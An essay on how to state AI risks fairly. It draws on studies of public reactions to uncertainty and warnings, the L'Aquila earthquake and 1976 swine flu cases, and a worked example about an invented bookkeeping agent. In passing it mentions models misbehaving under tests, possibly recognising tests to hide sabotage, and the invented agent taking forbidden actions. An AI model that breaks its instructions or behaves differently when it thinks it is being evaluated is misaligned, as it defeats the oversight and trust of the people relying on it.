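On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the 3.9% rate made the number seem slightly more uncertain, but did not detectably reduce trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but had no effect on trust in the source.

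These findings apply quite directly to test results, such as the share of runs in which a model misbehaved. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, for two reasons. First, the experiments concerned facts about the past and present that somebody could in principle check, and people tend to dislike uncertainty about the future when they have to make decisions. Second, the BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, giving them 5.3 out of 7 on average, while many people distrust AI companies. They might see an honest range from a company they distrust as candid or as an excuse.

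Nor did these experiments measure whether people understood what the range meant. Seeing that a number is uncertain is only a first step.

### What a warning changes

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied wording but also tested explicit warnings. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing.

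The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, which means the data were that many times as likely if people's views had changed as if they hadn't. This is very strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. The result on safety testing is less certain because people answered different questions about it before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions.

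The warnings had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, which is closer to the subject of many warnings than general attitudes toward AI are. Hou and colleagues had only 97 readers, so they could not tell whether the warnings had no effect on this belief or one too small to detect. A warning can evidently make people more negative about AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

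The main experiment compared texts that described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", with texts that didn't. Among the 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to most of their views. Writers have other good reasons to avoid describing software as a person, but this experiment doesn't suggest that a single article describing it that way will alarm readers much.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean estimate rose from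 50.5% to 56.9%.

The paper's summary emphasises the median's rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean describes the change better. People chose among seven bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another, and this jump sounds like a much larger effect than the change in the mean.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

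The study measured how much the event persuaded people who had chosen to attend. It had no comparison group, and Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the paper. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the increase was largest among those with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour of discussion can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies, especially on a question where specialists' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

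### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics argue that stories about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

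The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
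| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The −0.42 is the only result here that points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The +0.18, which is in the opposite direction, was the only effect in the table that remained significant after this correction. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

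This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. But respondents could rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors or a newspaper with one front page has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but says the effect on funding and regulatory attention remains an open question.

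### Extinction or everyday harms

Persuading people to rate the risk from AI higher is not enough to produce political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work in advocacy and campaigning at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail, but they do have a strategy to promote.

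In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

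This method ranks messages against one another, and the test had no group that saw no message. The extinction messages could therefore have come last and still made people more willing to act than no message would, while the messages about jobs could have come first without making anyone act. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give some reason to suspect that the messages about jobs had no such effect, because participants who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

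Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. Better wording might have raised the average for extinction too.

Their other claims vary a good deal in how much data supports them:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Extinction is the least compelling of six themes | Message test with 1,063 people |
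| Most people worry about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%) | Survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries |
| Years of extinction warnings have not mobilised the public | Opinion polls and Google searches, which don't measure political action |
| People resist these warnings because they avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives | Psychological research on other subjects |
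| Pressure over everyday harms can produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks | Argument, with environmental policy as an analogy |

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the psychological explanation applies to AI, and that campaigns about everyday harms could lead to shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

Two studies of other risks support part of their explanation. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives with help from AI. In the first study, with 1,007 participants, the story was about cuts to science funding that delayed the writer's medical appointment by 14 months. In the second, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. Writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading one by an expert did, by 0.36 standard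 deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second.

The effects on policy views varied much more. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and by an insignificant 0.10 compared with people who wrote about something unrelated. Making a danger feel personal may therefore help a campaign, but how much is hard to predict. People also don't learn how likely an attack is by vividly imagining the loss of satellite navigation on their way to work.

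### Higher estimates and political priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 185 Americans about extinction from any cause. Their median estimate was a 5% chance within 100 years, but the median chance at which they thought preventing extinction should become society's highest priority was 30%. Someone who fully believed Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could therefore become much more worried and still put healthcare first.

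Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This lowered the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as education, their answers hardly differed from the control group's.

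Another experiment gave half of its 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighting outcomes by their probability. Most of those trained did well on the practice questions, so they had apparently understood the method. Their priorities did not change, but their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group, so better understanding can evidently make people less worried.

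Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data cast some doubt on this. On a scale from −3 (current issues first) to +3 (extinction first), the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The groups contained different people, but the gap is more than ten times as large as the effect of either intervention. Earlier questions may have influenced the answers.

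Participants in these studies answered questions about extinction itself, so the findings apply to an unprecedented event better than research on unemployment or medicine does. But the participants only stated their priorities in a survey and did not have to pay for them or vote on them.

### Public opinion after September 2026

The warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment. Axios described an "online panic" in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The reaction weakens the claim that extinction can't get the public's attention, at least when the warning comes from people who build the technology. But the post's millions of views don't show how many people believed it or acted on it.

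To find out whether opinion changed, pollsters would have to repeat a question asked before September, with the same wording and a similar sample. They could reuse one from a July 2023 YouGov poll, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If agreement has risen since then, Coxon's post may not be the cause, because three years of other AI news came between the poll and the post. According to Axios, Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. A poll from August 2026 would be a much better baseline.

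Poll results depend as much on the type of question as on the date. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but ranked AI low when comparing it with other problems. Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern for extinction in general. In one survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In another, people ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind law and order. A campaigner, an opponent or a newspaper that quoted only one of these results would mislead people about how much the public wants governments to act.

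## Avoiding overstatement and understatement

A speaker overstates a risk by leading people to think it is more probable or severe than the speaker's evidence indicates, and understates it by leading them to think it is less probable or severe. Both a campaign and an official who tells people not to worry can move public opinion with claims that the evidence doesn't support.

A statement of risk is fair if it matches the evidence available when it was made, whatever happens later. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to give an accident a 2% chance and tells the public "about 2%". She has not understated the risk even if the accident happens, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in 50. Calling the accident certain would have overstated the risk, even if it then happened.

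Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, who advise on risk communication, write in *Convicting and Maybe Imprisoning Scientists for Bad Risk Communication* (2012) that speakers should try to give their audience the level of confidence they actually feel. This standard exposes speakers who misstate their own confidence, but a sincerely overconfident company would meet it. It is therefore better to judge a claim against the evidence than against how confident the speaker feels. The speaker should also say how hard anyone has looked for failures, because a developer who rarely checks its models will have little evidence against them.

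### Common forms of both errors

Speakers and journalists often overstate AI risks in these ways:

- **They present a test rate as a real-world rate.** A headline saying that GPT-6 Astra "goes rogue 29% of the time" would badly mislead people who use it for spreadsheets, because the figure comes from a simulated cybersecurity task with safeguards switched off.
- **They present a possible outcome as an expected one.** According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within months. Even if he is right about the capability, somebody would have to direct such a swarm or lose control of it, and defences would have to fail.
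- **They present a personal credence as a finding.** Some retellings of Evan Hubinger's personal estimate attributed it to Anthropic's researchers in general, as if a team had worked it out.

They often understate the risks in these ways:

- **They present a lack of evidence as safety.** "Testers found no sabotage" could describe ten tests or ten million, and the model may have recognised all of them as tests.
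- **They apply a verdict on present models to future ones.** Gulf News cites a 2025 RAND report which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command systems. The researchers added that this could change if countries let AI into those decisions. Without "at present", a description of 2025 becomes a promise.
- **They give an average that hides the tail.** An agent that causes $10 of damage per 1,000 tasks might do a little harm regularly, or it might cause a single $10 million loss in a billion tasks.

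### The reassurance before L'Aquila

From October 2008, hundreds of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, predicted larger ones from radon gas measurements, a method nobody has validated. At least two of his predictions were false alarms that frightened people. On 31 March 2009, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, convened a commission of experts in the city.

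Before the meeting, Bertolaso told a local official in a wiretapped phone call that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting would be "more of a media operation". The seismologist Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international inquiry into earthquake forecasting after the disaster, quotes the call in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

The experts were more careful in private than officials were in public. According to the minutes quoted in *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011), the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a repeat of the great earthquake of 1703 unlikely in the short term but said that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, told television viewers that there was "no danger" and that the situation was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should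 have a glass of wine, he agreed. Hall and Jordan place these remarks before the meeting, while *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) places his reassurance after it. Either way, the commission issued no statement correcting him, although two members later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with his claim about energy.

Late on 5 April, another strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had grown up in a family that slept outdoors after tremors, but this time he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay at home. Both died that night in an earthquake that killed 309 people.

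The earthquake doesn't prove that Boschi was wrong to call it unlikely. A 1988 study of three other Italian regions found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock in a swarm within several days about 2% of the time. According to Jordan, scientists could have known a week before the disaster that the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake, perhaps as much as 100-fold, but that the chance was still low. On that evidence, an alarm was very likely to be false. But De Bernardinis still understated the risk when he said there was "no danger", and this would have been true even if no major earthquake had followed.

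Sandman and Lanard suggest that the experts could instead have said that they can't predict an earthquake or rule one out, and that large earthquakes usually don't follow swarms, but "usually" isn't "always". This is far better than "no danger". But Sandman and Lanard also have the experts say there is no scientific basis for thinking a major earthquake much more likely after the tremors than at other times, which contradicts Jordan. An expert can therefore readily admit uncertainty and still understate a risk by leaving out known evidence.

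Mentioning only the 100-fold increase would have caused the opposite problem, since few residents knew how small the usual risk was. Demichelis and Ongaro cite research suggesting that people give small probabilities too much weight but ignore those below some personal threshold. A relative figure may get more people to act because it hides how small the absolute risk is, which is a reason to give both numbers. A fair announcement might have been: "There is perhaps a 1% chance of a major earthquake in the next few days. That is low, but many times higher than usual. If you live in an old masonry building, you may want to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor."

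In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge concerned how they had assessed and communicated the risk of an earthquake, although many reports said they were punished for failing to predict one. The prosecutor blamed reassurance about the risk for 29 deaths, according to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*. On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proven a clear causal link, as Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* reports. The appeal court acquitted all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld the result.

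### The swine flu alarm of 1976

Early in 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests suggested that more than 200 had caught it, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer was then head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency. The strain resembled the virus that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, but there was no sign that it had spread beyond the base.

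*The Swine Flu Affair*, which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for the government in 1978, is the standard account of what followed. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* reports that most of the experts who advised Sencer on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. None of them gave a number at the meeting, because they regarded these probabilities as personal judgement, not scientific fact.

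Officials then described the risk as greater with each retelling. Sencer wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, and noted that the 1918 pandemic had killed 450,000 Americans. Sherman Kent's colleagues had taken the similar phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so readers of the memo could easily have assumed higher odds than nearly all the advisers had in mind. Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return, and passed on a projection of one million American deaths.

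The memo also did not distinguish between how far the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. Few of the advisers expected it to be severe. Someone who thought that a pandemic had a 10% chance of occurring, and that one pandemic in 20 would be as deadly as the one in 1918, would put the chance of a pandemic that deadly at 0.5%.

In 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States against swine flu. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, reports that about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the end of the year, but no pandemic came and the credibility of public health suffered. Officials linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

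The memo's "strong possibility" overstated the risk, and Mathews's prediction did so much more clearly. Both would have been overstatements even if a pandemic had followed. The advisers put the odds at 2% to 20%, so a pandemic was always unlikely, and they may have judged the risk quite well. People remember L'Aquila as a failure to warn and swine flu as a false alarm, although the advisers gave the pandemic at least as high a chance as seismologists could have given the earthquake.

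### Emphasis on the worst case

Some people argue that a warning should focus on the worst case because it accounts for most of the expected harm. Reuel Stallones, an adviser on swine flu in 1976, reasoned similarly. He imagined four cases, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. The government could have avoided harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme, so a programme seemed right whatever the odds.

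In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg call this simplistic. The grid gives no weight to the side effects and expense of a programme that turns out not to be needed. Suppose a programme would prevent 50,000 deaths in a pandemic, but its side effects and expense are as bad as 1,000 deaths whether or not a pandemic comes. It does more good than harm only if the chance of a pandemic is above 2%. An adviser who privately put the chance at 2% should have been undecided, and one who put it at 20% should have been strongly in favour. Ford could not tell from the phrase "strong possibility" which estimate an adviser had in mind.

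A small chance of disaster can justify considerable attention and expense. In L'Aquila, even a 1% chance of a major earthquake was enough to justify spending a few cold nights in a car. But expected harm already takes severity into account, so a speaker who exaggerates the probability because the outcome is severe counts the severity twice. If a speaker describes the worst case without giving its probability, the audience cannot work out the expected harm.

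Focusing on the worst case can also lead people to neglect the most likely one. Neustadt and Fineberg think that Sencer's fear of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic kept him from planning for a year without one, which was also risky for his agency. Manufacturers needed an early decision because they had to order eggs to grow the vaccine in, but the decision to inject 200 million people could have waited. Russell Alexander, another adviser, asked what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

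Neustadt and Fineberg would have set a trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The CDC's staff had rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. If they were right, waiting for a trigger could have cost lives. But answering Alexander's question would still have given officials a reason to reconsider during the summer, when no second outbreak had appeared. A government could similarly announce which test results would lead it to halt the training of new AI models. However, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would be permanent, the trigger might come too late.

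### What false alarms cost

People also argue for caution in issuing warnings because repeated false alarms destroy trust. American tornado warnings are a good test of that claim, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

Research on the effects of false alarms has produced conflicting results. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and finds that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

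Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real event what they had done. A county's false-alarm rate predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is hard to explain if people ignore warnings because they remember the false ones. By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found that the actual rate did not predict protective action. Unexpectedly, the people who thought false alarms were most common were more likely to act on a warning.

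Experiments give clearer evidence of a cry-wolf effect, though in artificial settings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and computerised advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the effect was significant but moderate among the 354 participants. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a forecasting game and were willing to pay less for a real forecast.

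False alarms therefore probably reduce trust somewhat, but the form of the warning matters too. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment, found that the cry-wolf effect was stronger for flat recommendations to act than for forecasts with probabilities. Combining a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. The experiment found little evidence that explaining the recommendation could replace the numbers.

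Failing to warn people can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts failures to warn at other volcanoes, which drew lasting criticism, with a 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed. Vittorini told Hall that he felt "betrayed by science". The risk of losing trust is therefore a good reason to avoid presenting a possibility as a certainty, but not a good reason to say nothing.

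These findings are hard to apply to AI, because tornadoes give people quick and repeated feedback. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2036 can't be shown to be a false alarm before then, and even if extinction hadn't happened by 2036, that would prove little. If ten people each warned of a different, independent danger that had a true 10% chance of happening, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten happened.

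A warning that prompts people to prevent a disaster can look false afterward. The Los Angeles Times reports the optimists' argument that people averted most predicted disasters, including the Y2K computer bug, by fixing the problems as they emerged. If so, some of those warnings may have been accurate about what would have happened without the fixes. Anyone who warns about AI can reduce this confusion by saying in advance whether the estimate assumes that people will respond.

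### Alleged incentives

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to promote themselves. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the leading companies find doomsday arguments tempting because such arguments help them recruit certain kinds of people. The Los Angeles Times reports a more cynical theory, that the companies want regulation to keep out new competitors.

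Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying the potential power of what they are building. Sandman and Lanard think officials who sound too sure of themselves usually err towards reassurance, while experts who work for activist groups tend to err towards alarm. They base this on professional experience and don't count cases.

The same company can have incentives both to overstate and to understate risk. A model that can break into almost any computer may impress customers and investors, but customers are less likely to buy one that ignores its instructions. If incentives alone determined what companies say, we would expect them to talk freely about the power of their models and the dangers of future ones, and to play down misalignment in the models they sell. Anthropic's decision in August to raise its rating of the misalignment risk from its current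 models doesn't fit that pattern well.

People can have a motive even without a product to sell. In 1976, Stallones saw swine flu as a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology", and another expert at the meeting hoped it would show the country the value of preventive medicine. CDC staff expected blame either way. If no pandemic came, critics would accuse them of crying wolf, and if one came, people would be angry that they couldn't get vaccinated when they wanted or that the vaccine didn't seem to work. An official from outside the CDC also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

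Experts can also exaggerate in response to someone else's exaggeration. Giuliani was nearly certain that an earthquake was coming to L'Aquila, and Sandman and Lanard suspect that anger at him pushed the experts there into replying with near-certainty that there wouldn't be one. A scientist responding to the claim that AI will definitely kill everyone by 2030 could easily make the same mistake.

Comparing what people say in public with what they say in private is more informative than looking at their motives, because a motive doesn't show whether a statement is wrong or in which direction. We know about the error at L'Aquila from minutes and a wiretap, and about the 1976 error because the advisers later told interviewers the odds they had in mind. Reviewers who read a company's internal risk report, as METR did with Anthropic's, can make a similar comparison without waiting for a disaster.

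### A complete statement about an invented model

Tern 3, an AI agent that keeps the books for small firms, is invented, as are all the data about it. The table lists what a complete statement about one of its risks would contain.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Tern 3, which 20,000 firms use for 50 million tasks a year |
| Outcome and threshold | An action that its instructions forbid costs somebody at least $1 million |
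| Horizon | January to December 2027 |
| Conditions | The firms keep using this version, and a person approves every payment above $10,000 |
| Probability with range | About 2%, the median of five outside assessors, whose estimates run from 0.5% to 6% |
| Kind of evidence | Mostly judgement. Tern 3 broke its rules in 40 of 500 runs of a test designed to tempt it. Monitors confirmed 12 forbidden actions in a pilot of 200,000 ordinary tasks, and the worst cost $3,000 |
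| Disagreement | Four assessors say 3% or less. The fifth says 6%, because one fault could affect many firms at once |
| What would change the estimate | A forbidden action that cost over $100,000 would raise it to about 10%. A year with none above $10,000 would lower it to below 1% |

The entry for evidence matters most, because the 2% looks better supported than it is. At the pilot's rate, the firms should expect about 3,000 forbidden actions in 2027. If these are independent, a 2% chance of a $1 million loss means about one in 150,000 of them would be that costly. Nobody can check such a figure with 12 cases, so the assessors had to rely on their judgment of how well the approval rule would limit the damage.

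A hurried writer with the same data might produce this draft:

> Tests show that Tern 3 breaks its rules 8% of the time, and sooner or later it will bankrupt a customer. Experts have found that the risk of a major loss is 2%. But no major loss occurred in the pilot, where damage averaged only three cents a task, so Tern agents are safe.

The draft both overstates and understates the risk. The 8% comes from a test designed to tempt the agent, nobody has predicted a bankruptcy, and the 2% is the writer's judgement presented as a finding. The writer then treats a clean pilot as proof of safety, relies on an average that doesn't show the risk of rare large losses, and applies the conclusion to every Tern agent, including ones not yet built.

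A corrected version is longer, but a non-specialist can still follow it:

> Tern 3 is an AI agent that keeps the books for 20,000 small firms. Five outside assessors think there is about a 2% chance that it will cost somebody $1 million or more in 2027 by doing something its instructions forbid. Their estimates range from 0.5% to 6%, and the highest comes from an assessor who fears that one fault could hit many firms at once. All five assume that the firms keep this version and that a person approves every payment above $10,000. Smaller failures are almost certain. In a pilot, monitors confirmed 12 forbidden actions in 200,000 ordinary tasks, the worst of which cost $3,000. In a test designed to provoke violations, Tern 3 broke its rules in 40 of 500 runs. Neither result shows how often a very large loss would occur, so the 2% is mostly judgement. A single loss above $100,000 would raise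 the estimate to about 10%, and a year with none above $10,000 would lower it to below 1%. The assessors did not estimate the chance of anything worse, such as deaths, and did not look at later versions.

For a headline or a social media post, one sentence has to do:

> Five outside assessors estimate about a 2% chance (range 0.5% to 6%) that the bookkeeping agent Tern 3 will cost somebody $1 million or more in 2027 by breaking its instructions.

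The short version keeps the system, the outcome, the horizon and the range, and the word "judge" makes clear that nobody measured the 2%. It omits the reason for the highest estimate, the evidence that would change the assessors' minds and the warning that they did not consider worse outcomes. It also omits the approval rule, so a firm that lets Tern 3 pay large bills on its own might wrongly think the 2% applies to it. For most customers, though, the most serious omission is that smaller failures are almost certain, and a writer with room for a second sentence should include that.
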